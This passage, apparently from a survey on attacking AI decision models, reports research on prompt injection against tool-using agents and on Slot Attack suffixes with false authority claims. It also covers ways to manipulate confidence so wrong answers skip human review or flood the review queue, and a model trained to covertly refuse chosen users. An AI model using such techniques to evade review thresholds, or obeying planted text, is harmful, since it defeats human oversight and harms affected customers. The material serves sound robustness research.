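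A test can also wrongly make a model look safe if the attack never reaches the model. In the first version, an opinion in an extra field that Jev's format does not define had no effect. TypeSafe's service seems to have dropped the field before the model processed it, because TypeSafe charged for the same opinions in the state but not in the extra field.

The overall flip rate of 46.3% has two caveats. For 586 of the 862 questions, the "right" answer is the one that Jev gave consistently in ten runs. Language models that had not seen Jev's answers agreed with nearly all of them, so few are likely to be wrong, but the selection favours questions that Jev answers consistently. The rate also excludes edits that the review rejected. Counting them as failed attacks lowers it to 32.3%, which is still far above the noise floor.

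### Letters, sensor values and images

Lan and colleagues found that changing letters works much better with a longer search. One of their attacks, Charmer, tries inserting, deleting and replacing letters, and made an average of 5,756 requests per question. After the meaning check, it flipped between 28% and 59% of correct decisions on four sets of questions. A simpler letter attack with about 115 requests flipped 3% to 18%. At Jev's published price, the longer search would cost only about seven cents per question if each request has 300 tokens.

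Lan and colleagues tested eight ways of editing text and one way of altering sensor values. At least one of these attacks flipped 69.7% of Jev's correct decisions, or 36.6% after the check. The table gives results for some of the tasks. Its second column shows how often at least one of eight repeats of the unchanged request gave a wrong answer.

| Task | Repeats only | Any attack | Any attack, after check |
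|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 0.0% | 96.9% | 70.4% |
| Spotting spam | 2.1% | 83.5% | 54.6% |
| Answering exam questions | 1.0% | 99.5% | 52.0% |
| Judging a robot arm's grip and progress | 0.0% | 84.6% | 39.7% |
| Finding a passage when negation matters | 2.0% | 98.0% | 20.4% |
| Simulated driving | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Choosing a software function | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The first three tasks look worst partly because Lan and colleagues ran Charmer only on them. The largest drop after the check is for passages with negation, probably because changing a single word there often changes which passage is right. Without the check, a tester would have concluded that almost all of these decisions were unsafe.

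The sensor attack resembles the attacks on forecasts. In the robot-arm and driving tasks, Lan and colleagues changed values such as speed, distance and the state of a signal, within limits for each field, and updated any summary that depended on them. After the check, these changes flipped 14.1% of the robot-arm decisions and 8.6% of the driving decisions. They tried only six altered versions of each robot-arm case and three of each driving case, so a more thorough search would probably find more flips.

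For images, they tested other decision models instead of Jev. Ordinary damage such as blur, noise and low resolution flipped between 25% and 47% of correct decisions on five models after the check, counting a decision as flipped if any of 25 damaged versions flipped it. They also used the gradients of three open models to calculate small pixel changes, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. After the check, these changes flipped between 56% and 65% of decisions on those three models, but far fewer on most others.

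### Requests for an unwanted action

Wu and Lim measured the effect on probabilities separately from the effect on decisions. In their test, Jev chooses the next step for a software assistant that has just used a tool, for example to fetch a document. The attacker has planted a request in the tool's result. Jev can finish the user's task, use the same tool again, or take the action the attacker wants. The test pairs each of 17 user tasks with each of 30 attacker requests, for a total of 510 cases.

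The planted request raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 on average, but Jev chose that action in only 9 cases (1.8%). Adding a familiar phrase that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions reduced the average rise to 0.009, and Jev never chose the attacker's action.

Wu and Lim then let the attacker use the returned probabilities to improve the text. The search made 24 more requests per case and kept a new version only if the probability rose by at least 0.01. The highest probability it found averaged 0.084, about twice the starting value. Some of that gain could be luck, because Jev's answers vary and the search keeps the best one. Wu and Lim therefore sent each final text five more times and counted a success only if Jev chose the attacker's action at least three of those times. Successes rose from 9 to 18 (3.5% of cases).

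These rates are far below the 92.0% for commands in *JevAdvBench*, although both studies used the same version of Jev. Lan and colleagues also got a much higher rate. At least one of four fixed injection texts flipped 46.3% of Jev's decisions when they added it to the content under judgement. (The match with the overall rate in *JevAdvBench* is a coincidence.)

The attacks differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Wu and Lim requested an unrelated action, whereas the other studies used commands that name the wrong answer to the question. Wu and Lim also searched only 72 combinations of openings, endings and repetitions, and never rewrote the request itself. They counted only the attacker's chosen action as a success, while the other two rates include any wrong answer. Nobody has run all these attacks on the same cases, so the importance of each difference is unknown. Although the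 1.8% rate is good evidence that old attack texts often fail on Jev, it only weakly supports the claim that Jev resists texts written for it.

### Small shifts and large swings

Suppose the shop pays a refund when the probability of yes is at least 0.70. Jev returns 0.72 for a customer who is entitled to one. To avoid paying, the seller adds a note to the order record that lowers the probability to 0.68. The program no longer pays, although yes is still more likely than no. For another customer, the seller's note lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.20. Both notes block the refund, but the second has a much stronger effect on the model's output.

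The option scores from the open models show how much stronger the second note's effect is than the first's. With two options, an option's probability $p$ depends only on its score minus the other option's score, which equals $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The first note lowers this difference from 0.94 to 0.75. The second lowers it from 2.94 to −1.39, a change about 23 times as large.

*JevAdvBench* and *DecisionRobust* would count only the second refund as a flip. For yes-or-no questions, both place the boundary at 0.5, so a fall from 0.72 to 0.68 does not affect their flip rates. In the first version of *JevAdvBench*, the fixed opinion moved another 35.6% of answers by at least 0.1 in probability, or a quarter of a level on Score questions, without flipping them. Some of these shifts would cross a caller's own threshold. In an example from Lan and colleagues, a model shown a blurred picture of two parcels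 still counted correctly how many qualified for standard post, but its probability for that answer fell from 0.987 to 0.685. A program that acts only above 0.70 would have stopped acting on that answer.

Large swings are also common when the attacker adds an argument or a command. Hu and colleagues looked separately at Choice and Score questions that Jev had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. Their figures imply that flawed arguments turned about 27% of these correct answers into wrong ones with a confidence of at least 0.8, compared with about 41% for direct commands and below 1% for synonyms. On a Choice question, such a change means that the right option's probability fell from at least 0.8 to at most 0.2, provided that confidence never exceeds the highest probability, as in Wu and Lim's pilot test.

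Replacing a single letter in one negative film review cut Jev's probability for "negative" from 1.00 to 0.12. Across 133 altered Choice and Noul inputs in the curated set of *DecisionRobust*, Jev's average probability for the right answer fell from 0.84 to 0.40. Lan and colleagues chose those edits because they fooled several models, so the average drop is larger than a typical edit would cause.

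Wu and Lim's results look more like small shifts. At the start of the search, 13 of their 510 cases were within 0.1 of a tie between the safe action and the attacker's, or already past it. The attack succeeded in all 13, compared with 5 of the other 497. This comparison overstates how well a small margin predicts a flip, because Wu and Lim measured the margin with the planted request already in place, and 9 of the 18 successes had flipped before the search began. Fourteen of the 18 also involved the same attacker request, to dispatch emergency services. In the other four, the attacker's text made up most of the tool's result, and the starting margins were as wide as 0.47.

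When an attacker tailors an argument or command to the question, large swings are therefore more common in the data than one would expect if attacks only nudged decisions over a boundary. The data do not give the shares of large swings and small nudges, because the search in *JevAdvBench* continued past flips that only just crossed the boundary, and an action threshold other than 0.5 would add flips that neither benchmark counts. Near-ties also flip without any attack. In the first version of *JevAdvBench*, decisions on the questions with the smallest margins changed on 24.1% of plain repeats, compared with 37.9% under attack. Testing only decisions close to the threshold would find many of these unstable cases but miss confident decisions that a well-chosen argument can reverse.

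## Attacking the confidence score that sends cases to a person

Many programs act on a model's answer only if its confidence reaches a review threshold, and otherwise leave the case to a person. Tang and Zheng found this arrangement repeatedly in early uses of typed decision models, sometimes with a stronger model in place of the person. In one study they reviewed, the arrangement scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 93.1. Jev gives no separate confidence for yes-or-no questions, but a program can send every case with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer, as Hu and colleagues describe.

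An attacker can change who decides a case without changing the model's answer. Suppose a shop sends cases to a reviewer when the model's confidence is below 0.80. The model wrongly answers that a customer is entitled to a refund, and its confidence is 0.75. The reviewer would probably refuse the refund. If the customer adds a sentence that raises the confidence to 0.85, the program pays without review. A seller who wants to delay a justified refund could lower the confidence of a correct answer from 0.85 to 0.75. A test that counts only changed answers would miss both attacks.

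### Selective prediction

Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. Two numbers describe how well it works. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If $\kappa(x)$ is the model's confidence and $\tau$ is the review threshold, then

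$$\text{coverage} = P(\kappa(x)\ge\tau), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \kappa(x)\ge\tau).$$

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of an image classifier that is right about 95% of the time across all images, but 99.5% of the time on the 80% where it is most confident. This gain depends on wrong answers usually having lower confidence than right ones, and their attack reverses that ranking.

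### The 2021 attack on confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method the Attack on Confidence Estimation. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Get the model's answer and compare it with the truth.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in that answer, and keep only its sign for each pixel.
3. If the answer is right, change every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the confidence. This moves the image towards the boundary with another class. If the answer is wrong, change every pixel in the opposite direction, away from the boundary.
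4. Run the model on the altered image. If the answer is still the same, stop. Otherwise halve $\epsilon$ and repeat step 3, up to 15 times. If no size works, leave the image unaltered.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the fast gradient sign method to the model's confidence. Step 4 keeps the model's accuracy unchanged, so an operator who monitors accuracy sees nothing unusual. The attack also needs smaller changes than an ordinary one, because no image has to cross a decision boundary.

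EfficientNetB0, one of the models attacked, classifies 77.67% of the test images correctly. Its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.069 before the attack. An attacker who could see only the model's answers, and took the gradient from ten other networks, raised it to 0.301 with pixel changes of at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with full access raised it to 0.553 with changes of at most 0.005. The worst possible value for a model with this accuracy is about 0.558, which occurs when every wrong answer has a higher confidence than every right one. After the full-access attack, almost all of the 20% most confident answers would have been wrong.

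SelectiveNet, a network trained specifically to choose which cases to reject, was also vulnerable. In one version, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.12% to about 8% when the share of images accepted was held constant. In practice, an operator usually keeps the threshold constant instead, and might notice many more correct answers going to review.

The attacker also has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could provide this information. An attacker who prefers one answer, whether or not it is right, doesn't need it. For example, someone who wants a lender to go bankrupt could raise the confidence of every approval and lower the confidence of every refusal.

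### Raising or lowering confidence on every case

A review threshold should also catch inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them house numbers, for which every possible answer was wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, one type of model rejected 90% of the house numbers before the attack and only 2% after it. Another type rejected 95% before and 81% after, so the choice of confidence method made a large difference. However, the ranking changed on a second pair of datasets, so an operator can't just pick the method that did best in one test.

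Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe two attacks that need no knowledge of the truth. An overconfidence attack lowers the model's uncertainty on every input, so that wrong answers escape review. They class it as an attack on integrity. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty, so that people have to check everything or stop using the model, which makes it an attack on availability. If $U$ is the measure of uncertainty and $\delta$ the input change, the attacker solves

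$$\text{overconfidence: } \min_\delta U(x+\delta) \qquad \text{underconfidence: } \max_\delta U(x+\delta)$$

within the perturbation budget.

They tested only the overconfidence attack. Their most effective version raises the probability of the answer that is already most likely. In one test they mixed 600 images of familiar kinds with 900 of unfamiliar kinds and attacked the unfamiliar ones. With the larger changes they tried, the models began to reject familiar images first, whereas a review threshold is meant to reject unfamiliar ones first.

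The two groups disagree about ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks. Galil and El-Yaniv found that an ensemble was harder to attack than a single network. Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles were the easiest to manipulate of the methods they tested, and that networks that randomly switch off some of their parts at each run were the hardest. Both results can be true because the comparisons differ, but neither suggests that an ensemble is a safe basis for a review threshold.

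### The effect of adversarial training

Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs, gave little protection against their attack. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They ran both the overconfidence and underconfidence attacks on 23 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained.

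Their theory covers a question with two possible answers. If one answer has a true probability $z$, ordinary training should lead the model to return $z$. Adversarial training should lead it to return

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1),$$

where $\beta$ is how far an attacker can shift the model's probability. With $z$ at 0.9 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the model returns 0.74. An overconfidence attack then has further to go before it reaches a given threshold. An underconfidence attack becomes harder too, because uncertainty is highest at the boundary between the answers, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an input there.

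The results partly fit this theory. After the overconfidence attack, 10 of the 15 models trained on a small set of images, and 4 of the 8 trained on a larger one, were still no more confident on average than their accuracy justified. But for one model, the attack reduced the chance that an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one from 84% to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

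Lower starting confidence also has a drawback, because at a fixed threshold the model sends more ordinary cases to review. If the operator lowers the threshold to compensate, much of the extra distance the attacker had to cover disappears. Ledda and colleagues did not test ordinarily trained models alongside the 23. They mainly reported how far the average uncertainty could move, so their results do not show how many cases would cross a given threshold. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tries to address this gap more directly by training a model to keep both its answers and its uncertainty stable under attack.

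### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Newer studies extend these attacks beyond the labels of image classifiers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacks models that write answers to questions about pictures. The attack changes the model's confidence without changing a single character of the answer. No confidence measure the study tested remained both informative and robust. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) successfully attacks systems that learn which cases to hand over instead of comparing a score with a fixed threshold.

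The attacker can also be the organisation that runs the model. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an operator can train a model to be artificially unsure about chosen groups of users. The model then declines to decide their cases while its overall performance stays high, so the operator can covertly deny these users service and present the refusals as caution.

Misleading option names can make a typed decision model tend to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested this by changing the options' names while keeping their definitions the same. With ordinary names, a right answer from the open model Laya had an 81% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one. With misleading names, that chance fell below 50%, so a review threshold tended to accept the wrong answers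 and send the right ones to a person. This attack only works on systems that let outsiders name the options.

### JevBreak

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a review threshold catches attacks that change the answer. It covered seven systems: two versions of Jev, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Cloudflare's clef, and three models that users can run themselves (strands-2B, decider-4b and GLiNER2.5). The questions came from 240 records in 16 tasks, such as routing complaints and judging whether a suspected password in published code is real. The attacker could only add text to the end of one field, and wanted one particular wrong answer. Trying every wrong answer on every record gave 990 attacks per system.

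Their method, Slot Attack, builds the added text from up to four parts: a line that seems to end the document, a claim of authority, a statement of the wanted answer, and an instruction to give it. A language model writes four versions of each part to suit the record. The search adds one part at a time and keeps the five best combinations, then rewrites parts that help and deletes those that don't. To compare texts, it uses the score

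$$\ln\frac{p_t}{\max_{a\neq t} p_a},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the wanted answer and the denominator is the probability of its strongest rival. If the model reports $p_t$ as 0.00, this score can't show any progress, so the search first looks for texts that weaken the leading answer. It succeeds when the score exceeds 0.20 and a repeat request returns the wanted answer, and it may make at most 256 requests.

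The table gives success rates for decisions that were correct before the attack. The second column is an average over nine fixed texts. The last column shows how many decisions with a confidence of at least 0.85 became wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.85 after the attack.

| System | Fixed texts | Slot Attack | Every wrong answer reachable | Wrong and still above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
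| Jev 1.14 | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% | 0.3–4.9% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% | 0.3–4.9% |
| strands-2B | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 0.3–4.9% |
| clef | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% | 0.3–4.9% |
| decider-4b | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% | about 20% |
| gpt-6-luna | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% | about 20% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% | nearly 90% |

(Birur and colleagues give one range for the first four systems. They write that the threshold fails on two systems, but their figures describe three.)

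A successful attack typically took between 17 and 72 requests, depending on the system, and cost between 0.2 and 2 cents. Accuracy was a poor predictor of safety. Both gpt-6-luna and clef answered about 95% of the original records correctly, but the attack succeeded far more often on gpt-6-luna. The figures in the fourth column depend partly on how many options a question had. On questions with at least five wrong answers, the attacker could make the system give every wrong answer on 2 of 105 records with Jev 1.14 and on 66 of 103 with gpt-6-luna.

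False records worked much better than commands. A plain command succeeded on gpt-6-luna 1.2% of the time, and adding a note that somebody had already approved the answer raised the rate to 68.2%. About half of the successful Slot Attack texts for Jev and gpt-6-luna contained no instruction.

### When a review threshold helps

The program compares the threshold only with the confidence of the answer that the model returns after the attack, and has no access to the answer the model would have given without the added text. With a threshold of 0.85, the program sends a hijacked answer with a confidence of 0.65 to a person, who should notice text that openly names the wanted answer, but it accepts one with a confidence of 0.99. On the four systems where the threshold worked, the median confidence of hijacked answers was between 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.99 on GLiNER2.5.

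A wide margin before the attack can also protect a decision, but how much it helps depends on the system. Birur and colleagues sorted the decisions into four equal groups by this margin. On Jev, the attack's success rate fell from 0.62 in the group with the narrowest margins to 0.21 in the group with the widest. On gpt-6-luna, the rates from narrowest to widest were 0.89, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.84, so its most confident decisions were almost as easy to change as its least confident ones.

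Jev 1.13 reports probabilities to two decimal places, and this rounding may partly explain why attacks on it succeed less often at wide margins. The success rate was 0.62 when the search had a useful signal at the start, but 0.26 when the attacker's wanted answer had a probability below 0.01 and another answer had at least 0.99. Rounding can't be a general defence, though, because gpt-6-luna also reports two decimal places and its success rate hardly changed.

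The good results at 0.85 also depend on when the attacker stops. With two options, a score of 0.20 corresponds to probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so Slot Attack can stop long before the answer the attacker wants reaches 0.85. If that answer starts at a probability of 0.05, the attack has to raise it by 3.1 on the score's logarithmic scale to reach 0.55, and by 4.7, about 50% more, to reach 0.85. Birur and colleagues did not try to raise the confidence of hijacked answers, so the figures of 0.3% to 4.9% are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what an attacker who knows about the threshold could achieve.

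Other results for Jev are much worse. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, arguments and commands often turned its confident correct answers into confident wrong ones. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) ran Jev 1.13 on 1,440 tasks without an attack and with two types of planted content, which it calls conclusions and evidence.

| | Accepted at 0.80 | Wrong | Accepted at 0.95 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
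| No attack | 1,251 | 9 (0.7%) | 1,091 | 2 (0.2%) |
| Planted conclusion | 924 | 696 (75%) | 484 | 464 (96%) |
| Planted evidence | 700 | 586 (84%) | 350 | 317 (91%) |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 let fewer wrong answers escape review, but almost all the answers still accepted were wrong. These percentages have a different denominator from those in *JevBreak*, but that doesn't explain the gap. At a threshold of 0.80, planted conclusions produced confident errors in 48% even of all 1,440 tasks. The tasks and attack texts also differed, and separating their effects would require a comparison on the same cases.

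The evidence from a moderation test is more favourable to Jev. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "confident escape" as a harmful request that moves towards approval while the confidence of Jev's severity score stays at 0.7 or more. One of the paper's attacks, which tries to make requests look less severe, weakened Jev's response to 19 of 79 harmful requests that it had flagged. Seven of the 19 reached approval, all with low confidence, so a review threshold would have caught them. This result covers only one attack on one task.

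*One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) tested typed decision models acting as safety gates and found that when an attacker reversed decisions by altering the options, the average confidence margin barely changed. Over 1,410 reversed decisions, it was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after. Sending the least certain 10% of all traffic to human review lowered the share of attacked cases that wrongly got through only from 60% to 54%. Reviewing 46% of traffic still left 25%. The margin before the attack predicted which decisions could be reversed, but an operator sees only the margin after the attack.

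### Filling the review queue

An attack that fails to change an answer can still lower the model's confidence and create work for reviewers. Suppose a company handles 1,000 cases a day, of which 200 already go to review, and its reviewers can handle 250. An attacker targets 100 cases that the model would have decided confidently. None of the answers change, but 70 of them fall below the review threshold. Reviewers then receive 270 cases that day, 20 more than they can handle. If this happens every day, 200 cases will be waiting after ten days.

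Birur and colleagues found in *JevBreak* that between 66% and 91% of failed attacks on confident decisions pushed confidence in the right answer below 0.85, depending on the system. The assumed 70% is near the lower end of that range. At the measured rates, the queue would reach 266 to 291 cases, and the attacker would need only 55 to 76 cases a day to fill the 50 free places.

The measured rates come from a search that tailored text to each record, often with several attacks on the same record. A single text pasted into 100 complaints might do less. But the search was designed to produce wrong answers, and an attacker who only wants to fill the queue could try to lower the confidence directly. Successful attacks can also add to the queue if the hijacked answers fall below the confidence threshold.

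The attacker also has to get enough cases into the system. This is easy on a website where anyone can file complaints under new names, but harder with an insurer that accepts one claim per policy. Li and colleagues point out that a flood of harmless cases leaves reviewers less attention for harmful ones, so an attacker could use it to hide another attack.

Raising the threshold lets fewer hijacked answers through but makes the queue easier to flood. If the company cleared its backlog by lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70, some hijacked answers would start to pass even on the systems where 0.85 had worked, because the median confidence of hijacked answers on those systems was between 0.61 and 0.75.

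## When an attack carries over to another system

People use the word "transfer" for several things. A contractor who wants to silence the town's flood siren might build an attack on a home-made copy of the forecasting model and then use it on the real one. Another attacker might have the right model but the wrong threshold. Someone else might argue that because small input changes can silence a flood alarm, they can also fool a program that approves insurance claims. Evidence for one kind of transfer is little evidence for the others, so a tester should check each separately.

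### From one model to another

Suppose an attacker wants to set off the siren when no flood is coming. Their surrogate has the gradient from the earlier three-input example, (0.4, −0.3, 0.3) metres per unit, but the town's real model has (0.5, −0.1, −0.2). The attacker can change each input by 0.1. Following the surrogate, they raise the first and third inputs and lower the second, which raises the surrogate's forecast by 0.10 metres. The real forecast rises by only 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.04 metres, because raising the third input lowers it. An attacker with the real model would have lowered the third input instead and raised the forecast by 0.08 metres.

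If $a_i$ are the entries of the surrogate's gradient, $b_i$ those of the target's, and $\epsilon$ the limit on each input, then for linear models

$$\text{movement of the target} = \epsilon\sum_i b_i\,\text{sign}(a_i).$$

The sum is the overlap of the two gradients. Here it is 0.4, so the attack can flip a forecast of 3.97 metres but not one of 3.94. An attacker with the real model could have flipped the 3.94 forecast too. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the input change, the overlap is the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

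A surrogate can be quite wrong and still be useful. Suppose 72 inputs matter equally and the surrogate has the right sign for 54 of them. The 18 wrong ones cancel 18 of the right ones, so the attack moves the target half as far as a perfect attack would. If the surrogate has the right sign for only half the inputs, the attack doesn't move the target.

Gradients overlap mainly because different models learn the same relationships. Two flood models trained on the same river's records will usually both learn that more water upstream means a higher level at the bridge. They may also learn the same coincidence in the records. Some similarities extend to models with very different designs. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied large forecasting models that people can use on new data without further training. The forecasts were generally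 most sensitive to the latest inputs, so an attacker could guess which readings to alter without access to the model. However, one model, Moirai, also had sensitive positions specific to it.

The size of the target's gradient matters as well as its direction. On electricity data, gradient attacks raised the error of one model, TimesFM, by 27 times its normal value, but raised the errors of three others by only 18% to 31%. Zhang and colleagues attacked each model separately and did not test whether an attack built on one model worked on another, so these figures show that some models are more vulnerable than others but don't measure transfer. All the models they tested are public, so if a company uses one unchanged, an attacker can download the same model and doesn't need a surrogate.

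Some direct evidence shows that attacks transfer between numerical models. In the 2019 study of Swiss electricity demand, an attacker with a surrogate caused power cuts on almost as many days as one who queried the real model. The surrogate was trained on the same data as its target, which makes such similar results more likely. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, attacked three types of neural network that estimate how long an aircraft engine will last, and found the attacks "highly transferable". Whether a wrong estimate delays a repair depends on how close the original estimate was to the level at which the operator schedules one.

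### From one threshold to another

An attack that only just crosses a guessed threshold fails if the real one is further away. Suppose a model forecasts 4.15 metres and the attacker believes the siren sounds at 4.10. If they lower the forecast only to 4.09 and the real threshold is 4.00, the siren still sounds.

An attacker who is unsure of the threshold can lower the forecast further, but this requires a larger change to the inputs. Suppose they think any threshold between 3.90 and 4.10 metres is equally likely, and the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to 0.8 metres per standard deviation, as in the earlier example.

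| Attacked forecast | Chance of silencing the siren | Change needed in each input |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 m | 5% | 0.08 standard deviations |
| 4.00 m | 50% | 0.19 |
| 3.92 m | 90% | 0.29 |
| 3.89 m | 100% | 0.33 |

More reliable attacks need a larger budget and make the forecast look stranger. A town that keeps its threshold secret can therefore increase the budget an attack needs, but it can't stop an attacker whose budget is large enough to overshoot the threshold.

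### An attack that learns only from yes or no

The same trade-off appears in *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which studies self-driving cars that predict where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds. In the paper's scenario, an attacker drives one of those vehicles along a slightly altered path, so that the car predicts a turn or a sudden change of speed that doesn't happen. The attack needs no gradients or scores, only a yes or no to whether the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, for example 2 metres to the left on average. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from an altered path that gets a yes and moves it towards the original one. Between these moves, it takes small sideways steps that keep the altered path about as far from the original, which helps it get past dead ends. If a step changes the answer to no, the attack tries a smaller one.

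Most of the progress comes in the early queries. In one example, the measured size of the input change fell from 9.48 to 1.20 in the first 24 queries, and to 0.29 after 2,007 queries.

In the main tests, Li and colleagues used 100 traffic scenes from each of two datasets and allowed the attack 1,000 queries per scene. The attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases on models without a road map. One of those models, Trajectron++, has a version with a map, which reduced the success rate on the same dataset from 78% to 41%. Li and colleagues report input changes of 0.12 to 0.45 metres, but their results table gives these sizes only for another version of the attack, which only increases the prediction error.

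The attacker needs a yes or no from a program that compares the whole predicted path with the path the vehicle really takes. Someone on the road would see only whether the car brakes, and could not replay the same scene 1,000 times. A real attacker would probably have to practise on a copy of the prediction system, and the attack would then have to transfer to the car.

Li and colleagues also did not connect the predictions to a planner, the program that decides whether the car brakes or steers. For false turns, they required the attack to cause an error of 2 metres, and the attacked predictions were wrong by 2.01 to 2.33 metres on average. A planner that reacts at 2 metres might brake, but one that reacts at 3 metres would probably not react to most of these attacks. When Li and colleagues raised the required error in steps from 2 to 6 metres, the attack needed larger input changes.

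### A surrogate that sees one road

An attacker who can't query a system may still be able to watch it work. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a real intersection in Cologne. Vehicles report their presence by radio. Every 10 seconds, a learned controller uses the reported queues and waiting times to pick one of eight light settings. The attacker controls the reports from one of the four roads and can add fake vehicles to its two lanes, but cannot remove real ones.

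The attacker first watches normal traffic on that road and records which settings the controller picks. They train a surrogate on these records to predict the next setting. Before each decision, they follow the surrogate's gradient to choose the number of fake vehicles most likely to make the controller pick a different setting. The surrogate predicts the controller's choice correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one that sees all four roads. The table gives the average waiting time.

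| Attacker | Up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Up to 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Adds random numbers of vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Uses a surrogate that sees one road | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Uses a surrogate that sees all four roads | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always adds the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Attacks built with the much less accurate surrogate did about as much damage as those built with the accurate one. But the attacker who always reported the longest allowed queue did at least as much damage without any surrogate. The overlap formula helps to explain why. This attacker can only raise the reported queues, and a longer queue on a road generally makes the controller give that road more green time, so the attacker knows in advance which change will help. The contractor's attack on the flood alarm is similar, since lowering an upstream gauge reading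 will usually lower the forecast in any reasonable model. So a tester should try such simple rules before building a surrogate.

Access to more inputs increased the wait far more than knowledge of the model did. In a separate comparison with up to 10 fake vehicles per lane, an attacker using the controller's own gradients raised the wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for an attacker using the surrogate. When Saleh and colleagues let the attacker with the controller's gradients alter every report in either direction, the wait rose to 56.4 seconds.

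The attack also shortened the wait on the attacker's own road. With up to 10 fake vehicles per lane, that wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. Even under attack, the controller kept traffic moving better than fixed-schedule lights, which caused an average wait of 38.9 seconds.

It is unclear how well the result applies to other controllers. Saleh and colleagues say they repeated the attack on five separately trained controllers and that the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, but later in the paper they say all results come from a single controller and leave other controllers to future work. All the tests used one intersection.

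### One change for many inputs

Unlike the attacks above, which choose a new change for each input, a universal attack uses the same change every time, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. Basak and colleagues found such a change for models that estimate a machine's remaining life, and reported that it also transferred between models.

The main evidence on typed decision models comes from *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026). The attacker adds a short suffix to the content that Jev judges. The suffix may not contain words about the subject of the question. For example, if the question is whether a news item is about sport, the words "team" and "league" are forbidden. This rule is meant to ensure, without a separate review, that the suffix doesn't change the right answer.

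The search starts from a short phrase and makes 64 new versions at a time by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping words. It scores each version by the average probability of "no" that Jev returns on ten training documents, keeps the best 16 and repeats. It tries up to 5,000 versions per dataset, which can take about 50,000 requests. The searches for nine datasets cost about $27 in total.

Liu and colleagues then added each suffix to documents that the search had not used and for which Jev had correctly answered yes with a probability of at least 0.8. The suffixes flipped the answer on 114 of 264 documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. The rate ranged from 10% on two datasets to 67% on patents. A separate search for each document, with up to 2,000 requests, flipped only 32%.

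They also tried each suffix on the other eight datasets, which ask different questions. On average it flipped 18% of documents. The best suffix came from a dataset of full scientific papers, where the question was whether a paper was about computer science. It flipped 90% to 100% of documents on five other datasets, including news, patents and company descriptions, but only 50% on its own dataset. Most suffixes were far less successful, and only 11 of the 72 combinations of suffix and new dataset flipped at least half of the documents. The rates on the other datasets come from only 20 documents each.

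The suffixes often failed when the same question had a different format. In each request, Liu and colleagues asked Jev for both a yes-or-no answer and a choice between named options, but they used only the yes-or-no answer to search for suffixes. On five of the nine datasets, the suffixes flipped about half of the yes-or-no answers and none of the 150 choices. Attacks can also flip choices, though. When Liu and colleagues ran the search against the choice on two of those datasets, the new suffixes flipped 22 of 60.

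The result also depends on the caller's threshold. The flip rates use a boundary of 0.5, and the search stops soon after the training average crosses it. With the suffix, the average probability of yes was between 0.45 and 0.64 on all nine datasets. A shop that pays a refund only when the probability of yes reaches 0.70 would therefore probably see a higher rate of suppressed refunds than 43%. A program that acts on a "no" only when its probability is above 0.85 would probably see far fewer flips, unless the attacker searched for longer.

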